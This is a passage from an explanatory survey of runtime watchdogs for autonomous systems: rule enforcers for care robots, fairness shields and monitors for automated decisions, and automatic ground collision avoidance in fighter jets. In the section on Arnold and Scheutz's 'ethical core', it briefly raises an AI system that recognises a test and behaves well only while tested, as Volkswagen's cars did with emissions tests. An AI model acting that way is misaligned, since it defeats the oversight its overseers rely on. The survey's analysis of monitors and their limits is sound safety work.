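| What the robot detects after the patient stops | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| All repetitions done | Show the next exercise after a minute |
| Too few repetitions | Encourage the patient |
| Too few repetitions, already encouraged | Ask on the screen |
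| Too few repetitions, already encouraged, physical problem | Suspend the session and alert the nurse |
| Too few repetitions, not yet encouraged, physical problem | Encourage the patient |
| All repetitions done, physical problem | Show the next exercise after a minute |

A patient who stops early because of pain therefore gets encouragement first. De Sanctis and colleagues intended this to help the robot tell a lack of motivation from an injury, and they leave severe problems to the robot's ordinary programming. The last row, in which a patient who finishes a set and then feels unwell simply gets the next exercise, is harder to defend. The mealtime rule has a similar flaw. Its last exception alerts the nurse if the patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), but it comes after exceptions for patients who are asleep and for those in REM sleep, when people dream most.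 By the same logic, a patient who is awake, at risk and not yet ready for lunch only gets a reminder to eat.

The wording alone does not settle how exceptions combine. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related notation in which the outermost exception that applies seems to decide by itself. Under that reading, the exercise rule would mean calling the nurse in every row with a physical problem. An ethicist who approved the sentence in English could have understood it either way.

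### From a sensor reading to an action

The enforcer in SLEEC@run.time is a watchdog component that runs outside the robot's own control software. It follows a loop that software engineers call MAPE-K: monitor, analyse, plan and execute, using shared knowledge about the robot and the rules. One pass during an exercise session goes like this:

1. The monitor collects data from the robot's sensors and the smartwatch, and turns them into conditions that are true or false, such as "did fewer repetitions than expected".
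2. When a condition changes, the enforcer analyses the situation by running a formal model of the rules, which determines whether any of them applies.
3. The same run produces a plan, in the form of one or more obligations such as "encourage the user".
4. The executor translates the obligations into tasks, such as speaking a sentence, and sends them to the robot, which gives them priority over whatever it had planned.

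The formal model is an abstract state machine, which describes mathematically how a system moves from one state to the next and can be run on a computer. Engineers can therefore check the model for conflicts, such as obligations to open and close a door at the same time, and then use the same model on the working robot. They can also replace the model without stopping the robot. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which people revise the rules in response to signs of trouble during operation.

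This enforcer has less control over the robot than Arkin's governor has over a drone. The governor checks each proposed attack and can block it, while the enforcer assesses the situation and sends instructions that the robot's own software must carry out once it can safely change tasks. Unlike the Simplex architecture, SLEEC@run.time has no second controller to fall back on, so a fault in the task software could stop the robot from following a correct instruction.

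### Whether the ethics-critical region is a margin

De Sanctis and colleagues divide the robot's possible situations into three regions. In the *ethics-respectful* region, none of the rules applies and the robot continues its work. In the *ethics-critical* region, the condition of at least one rule holds. The robot's behaviour may be unacceptable there, but some sequence of actions would correct it. In the *ethics-disregarding* region, the behaviour is unacceptable and no sequence of actions would correct it. A robot can end up there because it has no rules, its rules don't cover the situation, or it fails to carry out an obligation.

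The ethics-critical region, which lies between good behaviour and irreversible failure, is better described as a zone of recovery than as an ethical margin. An ethical margin keeps a system short of a breach, whereas this enforcer acts only after the robot has entered a region where its behaviour may already be a breach. The watchdog of the care robot in the corridor, for example, acts at 0.75 m so that the robot never comes within 0.5 m of a resident. A rule of the form "if the robot is within 0.5 m, then back away" would apply only once the robot was too close. Sha's recovery region, despite its name, lies wholly within the system's limits.

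The ethics-critical region also includes ordinary events. One of the nine rules requires the robot to deliver lunch when the patient is ready for it, so a patient who sits down to eat puts the robot in the region. Being in the region is therefore little indication of how close the robot is to doing something wrong. The conditions are all true or false, and the enforcer has no measure of distance.

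Designers can still build a margin into a rule's conditions. The formal model treats a room as too warm for exercise from 26°C. If heat became harmful to these patients at 30°C, the rule would have a margin of four degrees. De Sanctis and colleagues don't explain why they chose 26, and a badly chosen threshold can make a sensible rule fail. Their companion paper describes a firefighting drone that sounds an alarm when its camera starts, unless a person is nearby, in which case it flies home. The drone no longer has to fly home above 35°C, which the designers take as evidence of a fire. On a hot afternoon the air could reach 36°C without a fire, and the rule would no longer send the drone away from a bystander.

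A more serious difficulty is that the enforcer cannot distinguish the ethics-respectful region from the part of the ethics-disregarding region that its rules fail to cover. If the rules omit some danger, no condition holds and the enforcer sends no instruction, just as it would if nothing were wrong. De Sanctis and colleagues avoid this problem in theory by defining the ethics-respectful region on the assumption that the set of rules is complete.

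### What the tests measured

To check the nine rules, De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four academics in computing-related fields who had published research on SLEEC rules. They held the interviews one at a time and revised the rules along the way. The academics found the rules generally correct but asked for clarifications, and one proposed a new rule for patients who complain of tiredness. They disagreed about a rule that forbids the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. Two thought it protected the patient's autonomy, while a third regarded it as a legal requirement, and the researchers agreed with the third. The study reports no interviews with patients or nurses, who would be more likely to know what goes wrong in an exercise session.

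The main experiment tested whether the enforcer follows the rules. The researchers generated 750 random combinations of conditions and worked out the correct obligation for each from the rules. They then fed the conditions to the system through a small wheeled robot, with the enforcer running on a nearby workstation. The enforcer produced the correct obligation all 750 times. A statistical rule of thumb for trials with no failures suggests that its error rate on combinations like these is probably below 0.4%.

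The delay was also short, with the robot receiving its instruction an average of 76.1 milliseconds after a simulated condition changed, and 104 at most. Running the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds of that, but the whole enforcer took 43.6, probably because it also had to update its record of the situation and call the separate program that runs the rules. A tenth of a second is negligible for a robot that encourages people to exercise, but it would add about 5 cm to the margin for the care robot in the corridor. The measurement also leaves out the time real sensors need to recognise a condition and the time the robot needs to act on the instruction.

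To see how the system handles more rules, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 110 artificial rule sets, each with 10 to 60 rules and 2 to 20 clauses per rule, and ran 50 tests on each set. The running time grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses.

| Size of the rule set | Average time to run the rules |
|---|---|
| 10 rules with 2 clauses each, close to the rehabilitation example | 3 ms |
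| 40 rules with 2 clauses each, close to a published set for self-driving cars | 15 ms |
| About 300 clauses in total | Around 300 ms |

Extrapolating from these figures suggests that the largest set, with 1,200 clauses, would need four or five seconds. The researchers consider sets of that size unlikely in practice. That may be true for a robot with one job in one building, but a general household robot would need to deal with many more situations, and every exception added to fix an oversight makes the set longer.

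The group also tried the exercise rule on ARI, a commercial humanoid robot. The robot displayed exercises and asked for the user's input on its screen when the rule required it. This prototype did not yet implement time limits, so it could not handle the one-minute rest in the exercise rule or the five-minute deadline for waking a patient at mealtimes. GSSI Robotics' *Replication Package* contains the code and test cases for repeating the experiments.

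The 750 tests of SLEEC@run.time support the claim that it correctly follows its rules. This is narrower than De Sanctis and colleagues' conclusion that it is effective at enforcing ethical principles. The expected answers came from the same rules, so if a bad rule produced a bad instruction, the test would still pass. For example, the enforcer passes when it encourages a patient who has stopped because of pain.

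The tests also don't measure the miss rate that would matter to a patient. To do that, someone would have to watch the robot with real patients and judge its behaviour independently of the rules.

### Rules that are wrong or missing

Calinescu and colleagues give an example of a reasonable rule that fails badly. If their home-care robot finds its user on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes, unless the user does not agree to the call, in which case it must not call during that time. The exception protects the user's right to refuse help. But an unconscious user cannot agree to anything, so an enforcer that followed the rule perfectly would stop the robot from calling for help.

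The same exception conflicts with another rule, under which the robot must call for help within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If a user falls, refuses help, and a fire breaks out a minute later, the robot cannot obey both rules. Calinescu and colleagues shorten the ban on calling to one minute and apply it only if the user is responsive. The robot therefore needs a new ability to ask "Are you okay?" and recognise whether the user answers. The revised rule is better, but a robot that mistakes a groan for a reply could still delay the call.

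Such gaps are common, even in rules that experts have reviewed. In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) examined 233 rules for nine systems, including care robots, self-driving cars and a hospital triage assistant. A group that included an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist and several engineers had written the rules and checked them by hand. Their software still found 38 gaps, with at least one in each of the nine sets, and 20 conflicts that arise only in particular situations.

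To find a gap, the software needs a list of "concerns", things the system must never do. For each concern, it searches for a sequence of events that obeys every rule but still leads to the concern. If it finds one, the rules are insufficient, and the experts can study the sequence to see what went wrong. They accepted 38 of the 44 gaps the software reported and dismissed the other six as the result of overly general concerns. Some cases took long discussion, such as whether it is bad for patients to be able to disconnect their health sensors.

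This method can prove that a set of rules prevents every listed concern, but it cannot find concerns that nobody listed. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell when a set of rules is sufficient, and they call for formal criteria for when to stop adding rules. They also regard cancelling a project as a good outcome if the people involved cannot agree on rules, or if the robot would need abilities that engineers cannot provide. This is sound advice, but it depends on developers being willing to give up a product over a problem that may never occur.

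Even a complete set of rules may not suit everyone. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self Adaptive Systems* (2026) criticises fixed ethical rules because people's preferences differ, change with the context and conflict with one another. De Sanctis and colleagues' system partly addresses this criticism because it accepts new rules while it runs, including rules adapted to a particular patient. Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming*, propose another way to make a system's ethical behaviour depend on its context. With either approach, people still have to find out what a patient wants and decide whose preference prevails when two patients share a room.

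### The objection that a stop comes too late

Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz, who study human–robot interaction at Tufts University, object to relying on any safeguard that acts after a system has started misbehaving. *The “big red button” is too late* criticizes proposals for an emergency stop that an AI system cannot learn to resist. These proposals address whether the button will work, but not how anyone would know when to press it. By the time an operator notices a violation, the harm may be done, and the system may have been learning the wrong things for months.

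One example is a rescue robot that earns rewards by reporting the locations of wounded people and learns that it can earn more by wounding healthy people. A stop button would help only after the robot had wounded someone, unless an operator somehow guessed what it was about to do.

Arnold and Scheutz propose continual testing instead. An "ethical core", running beneath the robot's main software, would copy that software at irregular intervals and test the copy in a simulated, ethically difficult situation with a known right answer, while the original continued to work. If the copy failed, the core would shut down the original safely. The copy must not be able to recognise the test, or it could behave well only while being tested, as Volkswagen's cars did when they detected emissions tests and polluted less. The ethical core has not been tested in experiments, and it would be very difficult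 to build a simulation convincing enough to fool a capable system that works in a busy hospital.

People who build enforcers can reasonably reply that an enforcer differs from an emergency stop because it checks the rules whenever a condition changes and usually responds with a small correction, such as a question on a screen. Its rules are also explicit, so engineers can inspect and verify them in advance, as Arnold and Scheutz say they would prefer. They intend the ethical core for systems whose inner workings nobody can examine, and they would keep a stop button as a back-up. Their argument is therefore strongest against a watchdog that can only shut the system down.

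Part of the objection still applies to SLEEC@run.time. Its enforcer checks continuously, but it responds only to conditions that already hold and does not predict what will happen. It could stop the rescue robot in time only if someone had written a rule whose condition becomes true before the injury, such as "if the robot is moving fast towards a person". It also does not examine what the robot has learned. Winfield's consequence engine did predict outcomes, but in an arena with one known hazard and robots that moved in nearly straight lines.

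Developers could combine the two approaches by running the simulated tests on a robot together with its enforcer. A failed test would point to a missing or faulty rule before anyone got hurt. For example, a scenario with an unconscious resident would have exposed the flaw in the rule about calling for help. However, someone would have had to think of that scenario and specify the right response, and that person could then have corrected the rule directly.

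## Keeping automated decisions within a fairness limit

Most rules for robots are either kept or broken, so it is hard to say how close a robot is to breaking one. Some ethical limits on unequal treatment are easier to measure because they have a numerical threshold. Suppose a bank requires that the approval rates of two groups of loan applicants, A and B, differ by at most 10 percentage points. Anyone with the bank's records can check the difference, and a difference of 8 points leaves a margin of 2.

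### Demographic parity

Researchers call equal approval rates *demographic parity*. If $n_A$ people from group A apply and the bank approves $n_{A1}$ of them, and likewise for B, the requirement with a tolerance κ is

$$\left|\frac{n_{A1}}{n_A}-\frac{n_{B1}}{n_B}\right|\le\kappa$$

People dispute whether this measures fairness. Suppose that 60% of the applicants in group A would repay a loan, but only 40% in group B. A bank that could predict repayment perfectly would approve exactly those people, and its approval rates would differ by 20 points, which is 10 over the limit. To comply, it would have to refuse people in A who would repay or approve people in B who would default. For a similar reason, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), don't treat unequal average predictions as discrimination in their main example. They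 object to predictions that are too high for one group and too low for the other.

An alternative measure, *equal opportunity*, compares approval rates only among people who would repay. The bank with perfect foresight satisfies it. The choice of measure matters because, as UMass' *AI Safety* points out, several common definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once.

There is still a good argument for demographic parity. If group B repays less often because employers underpaid its members for decades, a measure that takes repayment as given passes the disadvantage on. Demographic parity is also easier to check, because it requires only a list of applicants and decisions. A bank never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) acknowledge in *Algorithmic Fairness* that research on equal opportunity usually assumes that it does.

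### How a fairness shield picks the decisions to change

*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a watchdog component, called a shield, that enforces such a limit. For each applicant, the shield receives the person's group, the classifier's recommendation and the cost of reversing it, then makes the final decision. The shield must keep the difference between the groups within the limit at the end of a fixed number of decisions, while making the expected total cost of its reversals as low as possible.

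To find the cheapest reversals, the software works backwards from the last decision, much as the Safe-visor architecture does to compute its fallback. A final record within the limit costs nothing more, and one outside it has infinite cost. For any earlier record *s*, the expected remaining cost is

$$v(s)=\sum_{x}\theta(x)\,\min\{\,v(s_{\text{follow}}),\;v(s_{\text{reverse}})+c\,\}$$

where θ(x) is the probability that the next applicant and recommendation are *x*, *c* is the cost of a reversal, and the two new records result from following or reversing the recommendation.

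Suppose the limit is 10 percentage points, the period has 100 decisions and every reversal carries a penalty of 1. After 98 decisions, the bank has approved 30 of 50 applicants from A and 24 of 48 from B, so the approval rates differ by exactly 10 points. The next applicant is from B, and the classifier recommends refusal.

If the shield follows the recommendation, B's rate falls to 24 of 49 and the difference rises to 11 points. One applicant remains. The shield will have to reverse the last recommendation if that recommendation is to refuse someone from B or approve someone from A, but not in the other two cases. If all four cases are equally likely, the expected number of reversals is 0.5. If the shield instead approves the current applicant, it makes one reversal now and none later, because any final decision will keep the difference within the limit. Following the recommendation leads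 to fewer expected reversals, so the shield lets the difference exceed the limit temporarily.

The calculation is feasible because the order of past decisions doesn't matter. The shield needs only four counts, the number of applicants and the number of approvals in each of the two groups. For 100 decisions, there are about 4.6 million possible combinations of these counts, far fewer than the number of possible sequences. Cano and colleagues needed about one second and 30 megabytes of memory to compute a shield for demographic parity. If the forecast of future applicants is wrong, the shield may reverse more decisions than necessary, but it still meets the limit.

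### What certainty costs

The researchers tested shields on four standard datasets about income, reoffending, credit and bank marketing, with groups defined by race, gender or age. They trained classifiers with five methods, four of which aim to reduce bias, and set limits of 5, 10, 15 and 20 points. No run with a shield broke the limit, whereas 44% of runs without one broke it for demographic parity and 65% broke it for equal opportunity.

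Some of those violations were probably due to chance. If an unbiased classifier has a 50% chance of approving any applicant, and each group has 50 applicants, the groups' approval rates will still differ by more than 10 points in about 27% of runs. The shield corrects these chance differences along with real bias, because its limit applies to the decisions people actually received.

For demographic parity with a 10-point limit, the shield usually reduced the classifier's accuracy by less than 4%, but on the bank marketing data the loss was 6.5 to 8.7%. One of the two age groups in that data makes up less than 3% of the people, so guaranteeing the limit with certainty reduces accuracy more. If only one member of a group applies, the group's approval rate is either 0% or 100%, so the other group's rate must be below 10% or above 90%. The shield has to allow for such cases even if they are unlikely.

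Enforcing equal opportunity reduced accuracy far more. The reported losses, which seem to be relative to the classifier's original accuracy, are close to those from a shield that answered "no" to everyone. The last column below is calculated from the published accuracies and the share of "no" cases in each dataset.

| Dataset | Reported loss with an ordinary classifier | Loss from answering "no" to everyone |
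|---|---|---|
| Income | 11.6–11.7% | 11.7–11.9% |
| Bank marketing | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| Reoffending | 18.4–18.9% | 15.9–16.6% |
| German credit | 54.4–58.7% | 59.8–60.3% |

This suggests that the shield often met the limit by approving very few applicants. Cano and colleagues acknowledge that always accepting or always rejecting satisfies the limit trivially, but they expect such behaviour to be rare. The table makes that seem unlikely for equal opportunity. An equal-opportunity shield has to decide on each applicant before it can determine whether that applicant counts towards the limit, so it has even less room to correct itself.

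### Period after period

A bank may need its whole record so far to meet the limit at the end of every quarter. Reusing the same shield each quarter does not guarantee this. Suppose 50 people apply each quarter. In the first quarter, one person from group A and 49 from group B apply, and the bank refuses them all. In the second, 49 from A and one from B apply, and the bank approves them all. The difference in approval rates is zero within each quarter, but over both quarters the bank has approved 98% of applicants from A and 2% from B.

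Cano and colleagues propose three shields for repeated periods:

- **Static-Fair** restarts the same shield each period. It guarantees the limit only if equal numbers from each group apply in every period.
- **Static-BW** keeps both groups' approval rates within a fixed band, such as 40 to 50%. The combined rates then stay within the band too. For a 10-point band, at least ten people from each group must apply in each period.
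- **Dynamic** computes a new shield at the start of each period, taking past decisions into account. It needs enough people from each group in the record. With no current difference and a 10-point limit, 20 from each group are enough.

They simulated ten periods of 50 decisions each. The results for demographic parity follow, with the loss of accuracy given for the 10-point limit.

| Shield | Condition held | Limit met | Loss of accuracy |
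|---|---|---|---|
| Static-Fair | 0% | 95.7% | 2.0–8.5% |
| Static-BW | 43.8% | 83.1% | 6.0–11.9% |
| Dynamic | 100% | 100% | 0.5–2.1% |

The dynamic shield is the best of the three if the bank can spare a second of computing time at the start of each period. Static-BW has a stronger theoretical guarantee than Static-Fair but did worse in practice because it stops intervening when too few people from one group apply.

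### A stricter target inside the limit

The dynamic shield tends to keep the difference just inside the limit, since reducing it further would require more reversals. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) adds what amounts to an ethical margin. Designers set an outer limit for the short term and a stricter target for the long run. They also choose a tolerated failure probability, as in the Safe-visor architecture.

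An energy shield reverses decisions at random, and the probability rises with the distance from the target. In one version, the target is for 50% of decisions to favour A. If the running share is 55%, the shield has a 27% chance of reversing a further decision for A. At 60%, the chance is 72%.

In tests with 500 decisions, an outer limit of 15 points and a target of 7.5, the energy shield ended with an average difference of 2.6 points after about 25 reversals. The dynamic shield, which had only the outer limit, ended with an average of 7.2 points after about 6 reversals. The energy shield is therefore better for an organisation that wants near-equality, but the dynamic shield also kept the average within the 7.5-point target, with about a quarter of the reversals.

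The long-term guarantee assumes that the classifier's approval rates stay constant. The general short-term bound is also very loose. For a target of 50% and limits of 40% and 60%, it guarantees a 95% chance of being within the limits at a given moment only after about 11,800 decisions. The researchers therefore calculate the risk exactly for the early decisions and use the bound only for later ones.

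### Building the margin in before deployment

Thomas and colleagues put the safeguard into the training of the model. They call their algorithms "Seldonian", after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The user defines a measure *g* of undesirable behaviour, which is above zero when the behaviour is unacceptable, and a tolerated probability δ. The algorithm *a*, trained on data *D*, must satisfy

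$$\Pr\bigl(g(a(D))\le 0\bigr)\ge 1-\delta$$

For demographic parity, *g* could be the difference in approval rates minus 10 points. The algorithm then works in three steps:

1. It splits the data into two parts.
2. It uses the first part to find a model that is accurate and likely to pass the test.
3. It tests that model on the second part. If a statistical bound shows with enough confidence that *g* is at most zero, it returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

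The option to return nothing is important because the user may ask for something impossible or provide too little data. A shield can't return nothing, since each applicant needs an answer.

In one experiment, Thomas and colleagues predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from nine entrance exams. Standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's, and the average errors differed by about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The Seldonian versions kept this difference within the 0.05 limit. In a second experiment, the researchers predicted which students would average above 3.0 and tested five definitions of fairness, including demographic parity. Their algorithms reliably met all five, while two existing fairness tools each failed at least one. The method also works outside fairness. With simulated diabetes patients, a Seldonian algorithm improved insulin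 doses without ever making low blood sugar more common.

A δ of 5% means a 5% chance that training produces an unfair model, not that 5% of decisions are unfair. Every applicant would then face the unfair model until someone replaces it. The guarantee also covers only people like those in the data, so it may not hold for a new branch in another city.

### A margin for sampling error

A Seldonian test uses a sample to draw conclusions about future applicants, so it needs a margin for sampling error, whose size depends on how many people are in the sample. A fairness shield doesn't need this margin because it counts the decisions it is supposed to balance.

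Hoeffding's inequality, one of the bounds that Thomas and colleagues use, gives the margin for a single approval rate. If *p* is the true rate and $\hat p$ is the rate among *n* decisions, then

$$\Pr(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With two groups and a total error probability of δ, each group can have δ/2. Setting the right-hand side to δ/2 gives an error per group of

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

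In the worst case the two errors point in opposite directions, so the measured difference must be at least 2ε below the limit. For a limit of 10 points and 95% confidence, the results are:

| Decisions per group | Error per group | Largest acceptable measured difference |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.6 points | None |
| 1,000 | 4.7 points | 0.6 points |
| 10,000 | 1.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 100,000 | 0.5 points | 9.1 points |

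With fewer than about 880 decisions per group, even a measured difference of zero isn't enough to pass the test. With 1,000 decisions per group, an unbiased model that approves half of each group would still fail about three times in four, because its measured difference would exceed 0.6 points by chance. The margin that protects applicants from a biased model can therefore also block a fair one, and a small lender may have too little data to show that it meets the limit.

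Hoeffding's inequality holds for any approval rate, so the margin is often larger than necessary. With a bell-curve approximation, the same 1,000 decisions per group require a total margin of about 4.4 points instead of 9.4, so a measured difference of up to 5.6 points would pass. Thomas and colleagues also offer tests of this kind, which they call "quasi-Seldonian" because the tests rely on assumptions that are reasonable but not strictly true.

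The formula also assumes independent decisions, constant rates, and a single check after a number of decisions fixed in advance. A monitor that checks after every decision has many more chances to be wrong, so *Algorithmic Fairness* gives a wider bound for continuous checking. Applied to each group, this bound allows an error of about 9.8 points after 1,000 decisions and 3.2 after 10,000. The largest acceptable difference after 10,000 decisions per group therefore falls from 7.0 to 3.6 points.

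Changing rates are harder to deal with. Suppose a bank switches every few months between a model that approves 90% of a group and one that approves 10%. After thousands of decisions with the first model, the margin would be tiny, but the estimate of the long-run rate would be badly wrong. Collecting more decisions from the same months would shrink the margin further without correcting the estimate.

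### Who pays for a reversed decision

A shield enforces a fairness limit between groups by changing decisions about individuals. Suppose a bank has approved 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B. A shield could reduce the difference to 10 percentage points by approving ten more people from group B or refusing ten of those approved from group A. If every reversal has equal weight, as in the experiments on fairness shields, the two options are equally good. They are very different for the applicants, because the second takes away ten loans and gives none to anyone.

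*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "levelling down" and argues it is harmful because it gives the disadvantaged group no direct benefit. Only someone who valued equality above all else, or expected indirect benefits later, could justify it. The objection applies most strongly to the equal-opportunity shields, if they did meet the limit by refusing nearly everyone.

Designers could reduce levelling down by penalising it more heavily. A shield can use a different penalty for each decision, so turning an approval into a refusal could carry five times the penalty of the reverse. Cano and colleagues suggest basing the penalty on the classifier's confidence, so that the shield reverses borderline cases first. But approving more people can also cause harm, because the bank loses money on loans that people don't repay, and the borrowers may end up in serious debt.

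The order of applications matters too. In the earlier example, the shield delayed a correction because it might not be needed, which leaves the last applicant to bear the consequences. Someone from A whom the classifier had recommended for a loan could be refused because of 99 earlier decisions about other people. An energy shield spreads the reversals more evenly but chooses them at random, and either method would be difficult to explain to the person refused.

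Shields also have to use each applicant's group in the decision, which anti-discrimination law may restrict. A Seldonian algorithm can avoid this, since it needs the groups only in the training and test data. It also changes the model for everyone instead of overruling individual decisions. *Algorithmic Fairness* suggests a compromise in which the enforcer slightly lowers the required credit score for one group. That would mostly affect borderline applicants, but it would still treat people with the same score differently.

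### Monitors that only raise an alert

An organisation can avoid reversals by using a monitor that only reports problems and leaves the response to people. In CSIRO's *Continuous RAI Validator* pattern, the monitor checks the system's outcomes against its requirements at times the developers choose, and sends an alert to rebuild the system when a preset condition is met. CSIRO lists Amazon's SageMaker Model Monitor, which tracks changes in the bias of deployed models, as a known use of the pattern.

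Checking decisions as they happen is often the only option. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) explains that realistic systems often cannot be verified in advance because they contain complex learned parts and accept too many different inputs. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents their later tool, which lets users write demographic parity as a one-line condition. The tool plots the approval rates and warns users when the difference exceeds the limit.

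That one-line condition compares the measured rates without a margin for sampling error, so it can trigger by chance when there are few decisions. Users can configure FairMon to pull early estimates towards an expected value, which reduces these false alarms but gives no guarantee. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) describes a monitor that includes statistical error bounds.

The FairMon researchers also used a public EU database to examine how the Google Play Store moderated content in December 2025. Software alone made more than 90% of moderation decisions about Italian and English content throughout the month. For German, the share varied widely and often fell below 80%, but it approached 100% at weekends. The researchers suspect that some languages have too few fluent human moderators. A shield could have evened out the shares by sending more Italian cases to human moderators, but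 if a staff shortage is the cause, this would have made it worse. An alert would instead have given someone a reason to look for the cause.

However, an alert does not protect people who receive unfair decisions before anyone responds. A bank could use both methods by counting the shield's reversals and treating a sudden rise as an alarm. If a dynamic shield that normally reverses about 6 decisions in 500 starts reversing 30, either the classifier or the pool of applicants has probably changed, and the bank should find out which.

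## Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force also counts interventions to judge the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a watchdog in service since 2014. When a fighter aircraft is about to hit the ground, Auto GCAS takes control, flies the aircraft clear and returns control to the pilot. It protects physical safety rather than an ethical requirement, and the component it watches is usually a human pilot. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning. Its arrangement still resembles the Simplex architecture, with the pilot in place of the complex controller.

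Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. A hard turn can drain enough blood from the brain to make a pilot pass out. Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*, write that such crashes are the leading cause of death in US Air Force fighters and account for a quarter of the fighters destroyed over forty years. The Air Force first tried warnings, but these had to come early enough for the pilot to react, so many were needless and pilots learned to ignore them. Unconscious pilots could not respond, and extra training did not help either.

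### From prediction to pull-up

The monitor repeatedly checks whether an automatic recovery would still clear the ground if it began now. Griffin and colleagues describe the cycle:

1. Satellite navigation gives the aircraft's position on a digital terrain map.
2. The software predicts the path of a recovery from the aircraft's current speed and attitude.
3. It scans the map ahead in the shape of a fan, which bends into a turn and widens to all sides in a steep dive. It divides this area into strips and keeps the highest point in each, which reduces the landscape to a single profile.
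4. If any part of the predicted recovery touches the profile, the software requests a recovery.
5. The autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path.

The comparison includes a vertical buffer of a couple of hundred feet. According to the FAA VAIL Project, a website on collision avoidance, the buffer covers errors in the terrain map and the height lost while the computer works. The system also checks itself for faults before it acts. As a recovery approaches, two chevrons on the pilot's display move toward each other. The pilot can override the system or switch it off.

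Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes a training flight in which a student passed out during a turn of more than 8 g. The F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds, while the instructor shouted "recover" over the radio. Then the aircraft rolled upright and climbed. The instructor couldn't tell whether the student or the software had recovered it until they watched the recording from the cockpit display.

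### A margin of 1.5 seconds

The designers ranked three goals:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not cause an accident, for example by exceeding the limits of the aircraft or the pilot.
2. **Do not impede.** Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation without interruption.
3. **Prevent collisions.**

The system is meant to prevent collisions, but avoiding damage to the aircraft and interference with the mission takes priority. It becomes inactive if a recovery might cause either. The designers therefore accepted a higher miss rate in exchange for fewer false alarms.

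The second goal limits how large the margin can be. To find that limit, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they were no longer comfortable continuing. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, call the resulting allowance a "nuisance budget". It is the time between the point where a recovery would no longer annoy the pilot and the point where the aircraft's best recovery would only just clear the ground. Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, put it at 1.5 seconds.

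The Auto GCAS team started from the largest margin that pilots would accept and had to keep the system's errors and delays small enough to fit within it. The designers of a care robot would instead start from the danger and add enough distance to allow for sensor errors and stopping.

The team also measured the margin as time, whereas earlier systems had used height above the ground. The table shows why for an aircraft at 450 knots, assuming constant speed, level wings and an immediate 5 g pull.

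| Dive angle | Height lost in 1.5 seconds | Height lost in the pull-up |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 30 m | 5 m |
| 30° | 174 m | 180 m |
| 60° | 301 m | 643 m |

A margin of 1.5 seconds works for both the steep dive and low-level flying. A fixed margin of 300 m would suit the steep dive but interrupt most low-level flying, while one of 30 m would leave only 0.15 seconds in the steep dive.

### The case for intervening late

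Suppose fighters dive towards the ground 1,000 times, and in one dive the pilot is unconscious. A watchdog that intervened ten seconds before the last possible moment would prevent one crash and interrupt 999 pilots who were about to pull up anyway. If it waited until 1.5 seconds before that moment, nearly all of them would already have pulled up, and it would prevent the same crash with perhaps one or two needless recoveries.

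Waiting has no downside in this example because the recovery works just as well later and a dive does no harm until the aircraft hits something. The argument fails if the designers cannot accurately predict the last possible moment for recovery, or if harm builds up during the wait.

Needless recoveries are also dangerous because they lead people to switch a watchdog off. Uber, for instance, had disabled a car's built-in emergency braking before the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The 15 test pilots interviewed by Lyons and colleagues gave the absence of false alarms as their main reason for trusting Auto GCAS. They had worked with the system for a median of two and a half years, so they may have viewed it more favourably than ordinary squadron pilots would. Lyons and colleagues also warn that a pilot who trusts the system too much might fly more aggressively and use the chevrons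 to judge how close to the ground they can fly.

### What the record contains

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a web page from the company that helped develop the system, reports 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved. In about 2016, the Air Force forecast that the system would save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the remaining life of the F-16 fleet. The number of pilots saved has already passed that forecast.

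Counting a "save" requires judging what would have happened without the system. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counted three saves on the F-22, which has a different version of the system, while Lockheed Martin counted only one as definite. Some pilots wake up in time without the system. In December 2025, a Taiwanese pilot passed out in an F-16 without Auto GCAS, fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet, and recovered after repeated radio calls from another pilot. The F-16 count is more believable because the system acts late, when a pilot has only about a second and a half left to wake up and start an equally good recovery. If it acted ten seconds earlier, far more of its saves would be doubtful.

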